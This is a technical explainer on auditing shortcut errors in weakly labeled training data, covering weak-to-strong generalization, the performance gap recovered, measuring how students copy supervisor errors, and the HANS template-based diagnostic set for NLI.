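# Counterexample and contrast test sets for auditing shortcut errors in weak labels

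## Weak labels, shortcuts and what an audit must show

A weak label is a training label from a source less reliable than the model that will learn from it. The source may be a small model, an AI judge that picks the better of two answers, or a person working in a hurry. Developers use weak labels because careful ones are slow and expensive to produce. Language models now do much of the labeling. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites early studies in which language models matched or outdid crowdworkers on several fairly objective tasks, including natural language inference (NLI), which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

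Such labelers often rely on surface features that usually accompany the correct answer. According to *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for mixed human and AI labeling, AI judges respond to the length of an answer and to the order in which two answers appear. When the feature is misleading, the labeler errs in a predictable direction, and a model trained on its labels may learn the error along with the task. An audit for shortcut errors looks for these cases, mainly with test sets of inputs in which the surface feature does not accompany the correct answer.

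### Supervisor, student and control

Much of the vocabulary comes from an OpenAI experiment reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels.

The small model is the weak supervisor, a term that also covers a judge or a person who produces weak labels. The strong student is the larger model trained on those labels. The control student is the same large model trained on correct labels, so its errors are ones the model makes even without the supervisor's labels. A gold label is one that people have good reason to trust, usually because an expert or several annotators checked it. The label pool is all the inputs that the supervisor labels for training.

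### A rule that usually works

Suppose a small model labels NLI pairs for a larger one. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis. NLI datasets usually split "not entailment" into "contradiction" and "neutral", but two labels are enough here. The small model has learned to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) called this the lexical overlap heuristic and illustrated it with two pairs.

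| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Supervisor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | entailment | entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | not entailment | entailment |

Word overlap is a shortcut, a feature that usually goes with a label but does not determine it. The pair in which the judge pays is a counterexample, an input for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

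Training data can favor the overlap rule. In the training set of MultiNLI, a large crowdsourced NLI dataset, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 cases that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right about 89 percent of the time when it applies. The 261 are weaker evidence against the rule than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" paired with "I care"). A model can account for those 133 by learning a second shortcut, that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction, without learning to tell who did what to whom.

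### What the usual scores measure

Two scores compare a student with its supervisor. The weak-to-strong gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, or the equivalent fall in error. The performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced, divides that gain by the improvement that gold labels would have given:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (control accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

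A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well with weak labels as it would have with gold ones. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. On reward modeling, where a model learns to predict which responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

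In a hypothetical example, we score the overlap rule on a test set of 1,000 pairs, 50 of which are counterexamples.

| | 950 other pairs | 50 counterexamples | All 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 760 right (80%) | 0 right (0%) | 76.0% |
| Student | 855 right (90%) | 0 right (0%) | 85.5% |
| Control student | 874 right (92%) | 40 right (80%) | 91.4% |

The student gained nothing on the counterexamples, so its PGR there is 0, even though the control student shows that the same model could have got four in five of them right. Most people would still call the overall result a success, because the weak-to-strong gain is 9.5 points and the PGR is 9.5 / 15.4, or about 0.62.

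The remedy is to score such inputs separately. A group is the set of all examples that share a class and a value of the misleading attribute. In the NLI case, the attribute is whether there is full word overlap, so two labels give four groups, and the counterexamples are the group "not entailment, full overlap". Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The weak-to-strong gain can also be measured on the worst group, and *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) reports both this and the average gain. PGR needs more care at the group level, because if the control student hardly beats the supervisor on a group, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means little.

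### Why average accuracy hides shortcut errors

Counterexamples are rare in most data, so a model can fail all of them and lose only a few points of average accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image classifier scored 97.3 percent on average and 60.0 percent on its worst group. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to classify hair color and the misleading attribute was gender, it scored 94.8 percent on average and 41.1 percent on its worst group.

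A larger test set from the same source as the training data would not help, because the shortcut works there too, and the score doesn't show whether the model learned the shortcut or the intended rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their location, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance once the shapes moved.

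The same thing happens with ordinary language data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on MultiNLI a hundred times, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All hundred runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test data, but on pairs that swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer", "the lawyer visited the doctor") they ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. Choosing among those models by average accuracy would in effect be choosing at random.

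Labelers show a similar pattern. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) had four language models label YouTube replies under five prompts each, and compared the 20 resulting sets of labels with human coding. On whether a reply was rational, most combinations matched the human label about 85 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, at least 13 of the 20 would have matched it on nearly every reply, but that many matched on only about 80 percent of replies. The models' labels matched one another more often than they matched the human labels. Rationality is a matter of judgment, so some of these mismatches may be differences in interpretation rather than errors. Still, these results mean that a majority vote among AI labelers can confirm a shared mistake. Choosing the combinations with the best scores did not help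 either. For rationality, those with higher F1, a standard accuracy measure that balances misses against false alarms, gave a more distorted answer to the research question that the labels were meant to settle.

### Random errors and errors that depend on the input

Two sets of labels can be equally accurate and still teach different things. The simplest case is random noise, where every label has the same chance η of being flipped, whatever the input. A rule with true error rate R then disagrees with the noisy labels in two ways: the label is right and the rule wrong, with probability (1 − η)R, or the label is wrong and the rule right, with probability η(1 − R). The sum is

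disagreement = η + R(1 − 2η)

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, concludes that as long as the noise rate η is below one half, a rule with fewer true errors also has fewer expected disagreements with the noisy labels, so the best rule still fits the labels best. This result goes back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. However, noise increases the number of examples needed, which in the basic guarantee grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², a factor of about six at 30 percent noise.

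Suppose one candidate rule for the NLI task is always correct. Another is correct except that it answers "entailment" whenever all the words overlap, so it errs on the counterexamples, say 5 percent of the pool. If 5 percent of the labels are flipped at random, the correct rule disagrees with 5 percent of the labels and the overlap rule with 9.5 percent. If the labels instead come from a supervisor that errs on exactly the counterexamples, label accuracy is still 95 percent and the correct rule still disagrees with 5 percent of the labels, but the overlap rule disagrees with none. Training that rewards agreement with these labels favors the shortcut, and more labels from the same supervisor only strengthen this effect.

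Label errors can depend on the input without causing this reversal. A tired annotator may make more mistakes on hard sentences but still be right more often than wrong on each one, a case Diochnos lists as Massart noise. The correct rule then still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels. A shortcut is worse because the supervisor gives a counterexample the wrong label every time.

Real label errors depend on the input, at least in Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) calculated that if the errors depended only on an item's true class, a model's predictions should disagree with at least 38 percent of held-out labels. Their network disagreed with only 16 percent, because it had learned from the pictures which wrong label to expect. The 38 percent rests on estimated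 error rates, but estimation error seems unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The practical lesson for an auditor is to keep weak labels out of the test set, because a test set labeled by the supervisor counts the student's copied errors as correct.

The damage from such errors varies with the task. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, used a medical image model to label tissue samples for cancer, with 27.2 percent of the labels wrong. They trained student models on 50,000 of these labels plus a few gold labels, and trained other students on labels with the same share of random flips. Students of the medical model reached an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of about 0.84 to 0.85, while students with random flips reached 0.94 to 0.96. On chest X-rays with 15 labels per image, the medical model's students did better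 instead, by 0.03 to 0.04. Most of the findings there are rare, so with random flips the false positives outnumbered the few true ones, while the model's crude "abnormal" signal still carried some information about most diseases. Even an exact error rate is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to what a student will learn.

### Four questions for an audit

An auditor who suspects the overlap rule has four things to find out:

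1. Does the supervisor use the shortcut?
2. How many labels in the pool are wrong because of it?
3. Does the student copy those errors?
4. Which shortcuts has nobody tested?

A diagnostic set is a gold-labeled test set built to show whether a supervisor relies on a shortcut, and that is the only audit question it answers directly. The best-known one for word overlap is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen generated from sentence templates. A diagnostic set has to include both sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the right label and pairs where it gives the wrong one. A supervisor that follows the shortcut will be nearly perfect on the first kind and nearly always wrong on the second, while one that just finds the sentences difficult should make mistakes on both.

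The number of wrong labels depends on how common counterexamples are in the pool being labeled. A diagnostic set does not show this, because its builder chooses the share of counterexamples, often half. MultiNLI has well over 200,000 training pairs, of which 261 are counterexamples, so a supervisor that failed on all of them would mislabel roughly one pair in a thousand, or fewer. If counterexamples made up a tenth of another pool, the same supervisor with the same diagnostic score would mislabel a tenth of the pool.

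To show that a student copied a shortcut from its weak supervisor, an audit needs a control student trained without that supervisor's labels. The models that McCoy and colleagues tested had no weak supervisor and learned from MultiNLI's own labels, yet in most cases they scored below 10 percent on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. A student that fails on the same pairs may therefore have learned the shortcut from its supervisor or directly from the training data. One control run is not enough, because the hundred BERT runs scored anywhere from 0 to 66 percent on subject–object swaps despite identical training data. Students also don't always copy their supervisor's errors. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students repeated fewer of them than smaller students did.

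A diagnostic set tests only for the shortcuts its builders suspected. Burns and colleagues describe learning from a weak supervisor as an especially hard kind of bias correction, because nobody knows in advance what the bias is. A supervisor can pass every word-overlap test and still label a pair "contradiction" whenever the pair contains *not* or *never*. To catch that, the auditor needs either a separate test for negation or a search that does not start from a list of suspected shortcuts.

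## Which label errors a student copies

A student that beats its supervisor has avoided some of the errors in its training labels, but an auditor needs to know whether it has avoided the shortcut errors. The evidence so far suggests that students often copy these. They filter out random errors well but tend to pick up errors that follow a simple rule.

### Imitation in the original experiments

With unlimited data, a student trained only to match weak labels should end up matching them exactly. Real training stops long before that, but Burns and colleagues saw students move in that direction on reward modeling. Accuracy on gold labels usually kept rising during training if the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, but if the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch (one full pass through the training data).

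The student had started to learn the pattern in the supervisor's errors. Memorizing individual examples cannot explain this, because every example in the first epoch is new to the student. To estimate how much this hurt performance, Burns and colleagues stopped training at the step with the best accuracy on gold test labels. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on language tasks, but it isn't a usable method because it requires those labels. Stopping where the student best matched held-out weak labels gave only about a third of the improvement on language tasks.

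They also measured agreement, the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which proves that the two share some errors. If a supervisor is right on 70 percent of inputs and the student agrees with it on 80 percent, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10 percent. A more direct measure is agreement on supervisor errors, the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the student repeats.

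Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels, including the errors, and they had not stopped training early. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data is limited. Another possible explanation is that larger models make fewer errors of their own, so fewer coincide with the supervisor's by chance, even if the models copy just as many. The agreement plots show only students trained on weak labels, with no control student for comparison, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

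### The same error rate, different errors

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues deliberately made the supervisor easy to copy. They ran a mid-sized language model on SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained linear classifiers on its internal activations. Supervisors used only the first few features and students used more, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The supervisors learned from 10,000 gold-labeled examples and labeled another 13,000 for the students.

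| Source of the label errors | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A supervisor that uses some of the student's features | Little improvement on the supervisor, and agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy |
| Random flips of gold labels, at the same error rate | Accuracy far above that of the labels |
| A supervisor with 300 features, plus random flips of its labels | Accuracy close to that of the 300-feature supervisor without the flips |

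The mixed case is the most useful for an auditor. A single training run removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Burns and colleagues then went back to their language tasks and compared six sets of labels with the same error rate. One came from the real weak supervisor. For the other five, they started with gold labels and flipped enough of them to match its error rate, choosing which to flip as follows:

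- inputs picked at random
- the longest inputs, counted in characters (the "longest prompt" set)
- the shortest inputs
- inputs on which the control student was least confident
- inputs on which the control student was most confidently correct

PGR varied widely among the six. Students trained on the real supervisor's labels often improved for a while and then began to fit its errors. Students trained on the longest-prompt labels fitted the errors much faster, while those trained on labels with random flips often kept improving throughout training.

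The longest-prompt and shortest-prompt sets are the closest of the six to a shortcut error, because one easily measured feature of the input decides whether the label is wrong. The overlap rule in NLI is similar, but it may be even easier to copy because its errors all go in one direction. A student only has to answer "entailment" when all the words match to fit the overlap errors, whereas fitting the longest-prompt labels requires working out the right answer and then reversing it if the input is long. Burns and colleagues did not include a one-directional rule among their six sets, so this comparison is a guess.

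They did test an extreme case by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak label and asked for the model's own view. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. The students had the same pretrained knowledge as before, but they could now fit the labels most easily by repeating the one in the prompt.

This result also matters for human labels. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may imitate human errors more easily than today's students imitate the errors of a small model. Similarly, a student may easily imitate the errors of the AI judge that labels its examples if its pretraining data includes a lot of that judge's text.

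### The part of an error that the student can represent

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly what a simplified student inherits from its supervisor. Labels are numbers, and the measure of error is the mean squared difference from the correct answer. The function f gives the correct answers, and the supervisor is g = f + e, where e is its error. The student can produce only weighted sums of a fixed set of features. With enough weak labels, it learns the weighted sum closest to g.

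Finding the closest such function is a projection, written P. It splits any function into a part that the student can represent and a remainder, written Q, that it cannot, and the two parts are uncorrelated in the sense that their product averages to zero. The student learns Pg, which equals Pf + Pe, so it differs from the correct answer by Pe − Qf. With ‖·‖² for the mean square over all inputs, this gives

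student's error = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

supervisor's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

weak-to-strong gain = ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖²

The student's error (its "risk", in the paper's terms) is the part of the correct answer that it cannot represent plus the part of the supervisor's mistake that it can. A control student trained on gold labels would also have the first part, since gold labels don't add features. The second part, ‖Pe‖², is therefore exactly the error that the weak labels caused.

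A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the errors its student will copy. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the student can represent the large component of the supervisors' error.

### Why unlabeled data cannot settle the matter

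Another of their examples shows that an auditor can't tell which situation applies from weak labels alone. Let u, z and v be independent properties of an input, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisor's labels are g₁ = 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The correct answer f is either u/2 + v or its negative, −(u/2 + v). Because the properties are independent, the mean square of any linear combination of them is the sum of its squared coefficients.

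| | If f = u/2 + v | If f = −(u/2 + v) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor minus correct answer | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's error | 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25 |
| Student minus correct answer | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's error | 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 1 = 8.25 |
| Weak-to-strong gain | −1 | 3 |

The inputs, weak labels and trained student are identical in both columns, but the student is worse than its supervisor in one case and much better in the other. Li and Cai prove that any procedure without gold labels will get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases, and more unlabeled data does not help.

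The example also shows that a student with a large gain can still copy a lot of error. A control student would have an error of 1 in either case, so the weak labels add 3.25 in the first column and 7.25 in the second, where the gain is better.

One tempting substitute for gold labels is misfit, the amount by which the trained student still disagrees with its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on results of the form

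student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

where ε is a residual term. If ε is small, disagreement with the supervisor is a sign of improvement, and anyone can measure disagreement without gold labels. In the example above, though, supervisor and student differ by v, so the misfit is 1 in both columns while the gain is −1 or 3. The whole difference sits in ε, and the auditor cannot see ε.

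Fortunately, not much information is missing. If s is the student's output, the gain is

‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2 × average of f × (g − s)

and the first two terms need no gold labels. In the example they are 6 and 5, and the average is either 1 or −1. A random sample of gold labels can estimate that average, and the number required depends on how noisy the labels are and how close the gain is to zero, not on the size of the student.

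The term g − s is zero wherever the supervisor and student agree, so gold labels on those inputs contribute nothing to an estimate of the gain. But copied errors occur only where the two agree. An auditor who checks only the inputs where they disagree can therefore learn whether the student improved, but will never find a copied error.

Random gold labels can also miss rare inputs, a problem Li and Cai treat separately. If one input in a thousand is a counterexample, a random sample of 500 has about a 61 percent chance of containing none. Deliberately collecting counterexamples for a diagnostic set avoids this.

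### How far the theory reaches

The identities hold for squared error and for linear students that learn in the same way from every supervisor. Li and Cai leave other loss functions open, including those usually used to train classifiers. They cover fine-tuning only where a linear approximation describes it well, and all their experiments use synthetic data. Moniri and Hassani's *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that most theory on weak-to-strong generalization assumes the model's features stay fixed, whereas Burns and colleagues got much larger gains when fine-tuning could change them.

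In experiments, larger students inherit less of the supervisor's error, although the projection account alone predicts that they should inherit more because they can represent more. This is probably because training is finite and a student learns some things sooner than others. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed linear students trained by stochastic gradient descent. They found that such a student inherits the supervisor's error in full along the directions it has already learned, but only weakly along those it learns more slowly.

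Other papers identify different filters. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies how the number of weakly labeled inputs can itself be a bottleneck, even when the student and supervisor have the same features. Moniri and Hassani examined ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights. In that setting, a student can improve on a supervisor whose penalty was too small, because the supervisor fitted noise that the student can smooth out. If the supervisor's penalty was optimal or too large, the student never does better. Liu and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to unequal groups.

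These results suggest that a student is most likely to copy an error that it can represent and that it learns early. A large language model can certainly represent word overlap, and it probably learns this feature early because the feature is simple. But this argument comes from simplified models, so an auditor still has to measure the copying.

### Counting copied errors

Suppose a diagnostic set contains 1,000 counterexamples and the supervisor gets 800 of them wrong. The student repeats 500 of those 800 errors, so its agreement on supervisor errors is 62.5 percent. The control student makes 300 of the same errors, or 37.5 percent. The measure of copying is the difference:

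copying = student's agreement on supervisor errors − control student's agreement on supervisor errors

Here it is 25 percentage points, or 200 errors attributable on balance to the weak labels.

The control student never saw the supervisor's labels, so its 300 errors can't be copies. They may come from a shortcut in the training data itself, from inputs that are hard for both models, or from tendencies both learned in pretraining. An audit without a control student would include them and report 500 copied errors instead of 200.

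The words "on balance" matter because the weak labels may also have prevented some errors. The same totals could arise like this:

| | Control student wrong | Control student right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student wrong | 240 | 260 | 500 |
| Student right | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 300 | 500 | 800 |

The student makes 260 errors that the control student avoids, and it avoids 60 that the control student makes, a net difference of 200. From the error totals alone, an auditor could tell only that the first number is between 200 and 500. Auditors should therefore save both models' answers to every item, so that they can identify the 260 errors and inspect them for a common cause.

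Some of the 260 will be due to chance, so it is safer to train several students of each kind and put a confidence interval around the difference.

A fair comparison between students trained on weak labels and students trained on gold labels must use the same starting model, inputs, number of examples and training settings for both. An auditor with gold labels for the whole pool wouldn't need the weak ones, so the comparison will usually have to use a subset. This may understate how much students copy label errors, because they fit their supervisor's errors more closely as training goes on.

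Even in a fair comparison, the student may do worse than the control either because its labels follow a shortcut or because more of its labels are wrong. Training another student on gold labels with the same share of errors, introduced by random flips as in the random set in Burns and colleagues' experiments, would help separate these causes. If that student handles the counterexamples nearly as well as the control, the first student's worse performance comes from the pattern of its label errors rather than their number.

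The measure also changes how one should read the finding that larger students repeat fewer supervisor errors. These figures are hypothetical:

| | Student's agreement on supervisor errors | Control student's agreement | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Larger model | 60% | 25% | 35 points |

The larger student repeats fewer of the errors in the weak labels, but the labels cause more of the errors it does repeat. Burns and colleagues' agreement results are consistent with both this pattern and a real decline in copying.

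In a task with two possible answers, a student that errs on an input the supervisor got wrong always repeats the supervisor's answer. With open-ended answers, the student can make a different error, so only the same wrong answer should count as a repeat. *Verifying Visual Claims Step by Step for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes this distinction for a small model that learned visual reasoning from a teacher model. On held-out questions where the teacher had made a confirmed error, the student repeated the erroneous claim in 7.2 percent of its responses after standard training, and in 3.6 percent after training that also used corrected versions of the teacher's steps. The corrections seem to have halved the repeats, but the count relied on matching wording, so it is only a rough guide to whether the student made the same mistake. There was also no control student, so some of the repeats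 may not have been copied from the teacher.

### Similar models and shared mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with a gold-trained student on ordinary language tasks. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 tasks from Burns and colleagues. They also trained each student model on gold labels as a control, and sorted the test items by whether the supervisor and the control were each right.

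When the supervisor was wrong and the control student was right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9 percent of the time. Because the task has only two labels, the student repeated the supervisor's error in the other 28.1 percent of these cases, which training on gold labels would have prevented. The student was also right in 42.2 percent of the cases where the supervisor was right and the control was wrong, so it had learned some things from the supervisor that the control had not. These students were trained with an extra loss term that discourages imitation, and plain training might well produce more copying.

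Goel and colleagues also asked whether one can predict the gain before any weak-label training. Their predictor is the similarity of the supervisor and the untrained student, adjusted for chance. The adjustment is necessary because two accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated. Two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of items. The similarity score is

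(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The measure is 0 for models whose errors are unrelated and higher for models that tend to make the same mistakes. The paper's version also uses the probabilities each model gives to its answers.

Students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, since the correlation shrinks to −0.35 when the accuracy gap is held constant. Goel and colleagues do not claim causation, because nobody has a good way to make one model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

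An auditor can easily compare possible supervisors by their similarity to the student, but similarity predicts the average gain, not whether the student will copy a particular shortcut. A student that has never used word overlap may be very different from a supervisor that relies on it and still learn the rule from 100,000 consistent labels.

The same paper compared 130 language models and found that mistakes overlap more among more capable models, even those from different developers. If this trend continues, supervisors and control students will share more errors without any copying, and audits without a control will overstate copying even more.

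A student's existing behavior matters even more in on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own answers and a teacher model scores them. *ErrOPD* (2026) tracked a single teacher error through this process. Students that already made the error in at least 0.11 percent of their samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 training steps. A student that did not make the error at the start did not acquire it. The threshold for the starting error rate was between 0.05 and 0.11 percent for one student model, and between 0.09 and 0.33 percent for another.

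The teacher can only reward what the student writes, so training doesn't reinforce an error the student never makes. A student did pick up such an error in one case, when it often ran past the end of a list. Training corrected the overrun but also taught the student the teacher's error of closing lists too early. A teacher without that error corrected the overrun just as well, and its student didn't learn to close lists early.

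Ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels doesn't offer this protection, because the student trains on the wrong answer whether or not it would have given that answer itself. Even in on-policy distillation, a clean test result is weak evidence that the student makes no errors, because a student with an error rate of 0.11 percent has about a 58 percent chance of showing none in 500 samples.

### Attempts to reduce copying

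Burns and colleagues had some success with a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. In its simplest form, it replaces the weak label with a mixture:

training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's current answer

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It lowered the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on inputs the supervisor had mislabeled. The loss should work best where the student already leans toward the right answer, but it will reinforce the shortcut if the student shares it. When the prompt contained the weak label, average PGR with the confidence loss was still only 4.6 percent.

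The benefit of the confidence loss is also less clear on smaller models. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than standard training on 16 of them, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

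Removing suspicious labels did not work well either. EleutherAI dropped about a tenth of the training examples, choosing those whose weak labels disagreed most with a simple classifier trained on the student's activations, and the results were generally worse than with no filtering. One possible reason is that filtering out wrong labels can also lower the quality of the remaining questions, which hurts the student on hard ones. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports this effect on mathematics problems.

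A student that copies label errors may still represent the correct answers internally. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues used gold labels to train linear classifiers on the strong model's activations. These classifiers were 72 percent accurate before the model was fine-tuned and 78 percent accurate after it was fine-tuned on weak labels. A model fine-tuned fully on gold labels reached 82 percent. So weak labels can improve a model's internal representations even while they distort its answers, and a modest number of gold labels might correct those answers afterwards.

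Methods that work on one pair of models may fail on another. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine AI agents searched for better ways to train on weak labels. They reached a PGR of 0.97 on small open models, up from the 0.23 that was the best result of two human researchers. The agents' best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

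## Templates that break a suspected rule: HANS

Measuring copied errors takes hundreds of counterexamples, and ordinary data rarely contains that many. One solution is to generate them from sentence templates, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs and tests for three shortcuts.

### Three nested shortcuts

With each shortcut, a model answers "entailment" because the hypothesis resembles the premise. The shortcuts differ in how close the resemblance has to be.

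| Shortcut | The model answers "entailment" if the hypothesis | A pair it gets wrong | MultiNLI cases for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
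| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence uses only words from the premise, so each count includes the ones below it. To test the shortcuts separately, McCoy and colleagues wrote the pairs for each broader shortcut so that they did not fit a narrower one. For example, "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run of words in its premise but not a grammatical unit, because the subject of "danced" is the senator.

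### Building the pairs

Each shortcut has ten templates, five where it gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. A program fills each template with words to make 1,000 pairs. One of the subsequence templates is

The N₁ P the N₂ V. → The N₂ V.

where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

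A model could reject "The book read the student" simply because books don't read, without noticing who did what in the premise. McCoy and colleagues therefore started from a vocabulary in which the nouns make sense with all the verbs, and checked any additions by hand. They also wanted to avoid failures caused by unfamiliar uses of verbs. For example, understanding "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" requires knowing that a clause can follow *believed*. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in every construction the templates need.

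HANS has two labels, although models trained on MultiNLI choose among three. If the premise is "The judge helped the actor", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could also be true, which suggests "neutral". But most readers would take the premise to imply that the actor didn't help the judge, which suggests "contradiction". McCoy and colleagues avoided choosing between these labels by counting both as "non-entailment".

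McCoy et al. took the model's most probable label, then merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment". Adding those two labels' probabilities before choosing made little difference, because the models nearly always gave one label more than half the probability. It could matter with a less confident supervisor. For example, probabilities of 0.4 for entailment and 0.3 for each of the others give "entailment" by the first method and "non-entailment" by the second. An auditor should use whichever method produced the labels in the pool.

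The same approach works for other suspected shortcuts. Suppose a supervisor seems to answer "contradiction" whenever the input contains a negation. Half the templates would pair a negation with a real contradiction ("The judge slept", "The judge did not sleep"), and the other half would pair one with an entailment ("The actor who never danced called the judge", "The actor called the judge").

### The original results

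McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN uses a parse of each sentence, and BERT is a pretrained transformer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS entailment pairs, range over the three shortcuts | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
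|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right label, but scored far below the 50 percent expected from guessing when it gave the wrong one.

BERT's average conceals large differences between templates. The pairs below illustrate the fifteen non-entailment patterns.

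| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer thanked the actor. | The actor thanked the lawyer. | 0% |
| | The tourist by the banker called the judges. | The judges called the banker. | 25% |
| | The doctors advised the judge who the actor saw. | The judge advised the actor. | 18% |
| | The doctors saw the judge and the lawyer. | The judge saw the lawyer. | 39% |
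| | The artist was helped by the senator. | The artist helped the senator. | 0% |
| Subsequence | The manager heard the actor resigned. | The manager heard the actor. | 2% |
| | The banker near the judge danced. | The judge danced. | 6% |
| | The artist that admired the senator called the doctor. | The senator called the doctor. | 1% |
| | The judges paid in the office danced. | The judges paid in the office. | 0% |
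| | Before the artist presented the lawyers arrived. | The artist presented the lawyers. | 10% |
| Constituent | Unless the banker ran, the judge shouted. | The banker ran. | 50% |
| | Unless the banker ran, the judge shouted. | The judge shouted. | 0% |
| | The doctor said that the lawyer slept. | The lawyer slept. | 22% |
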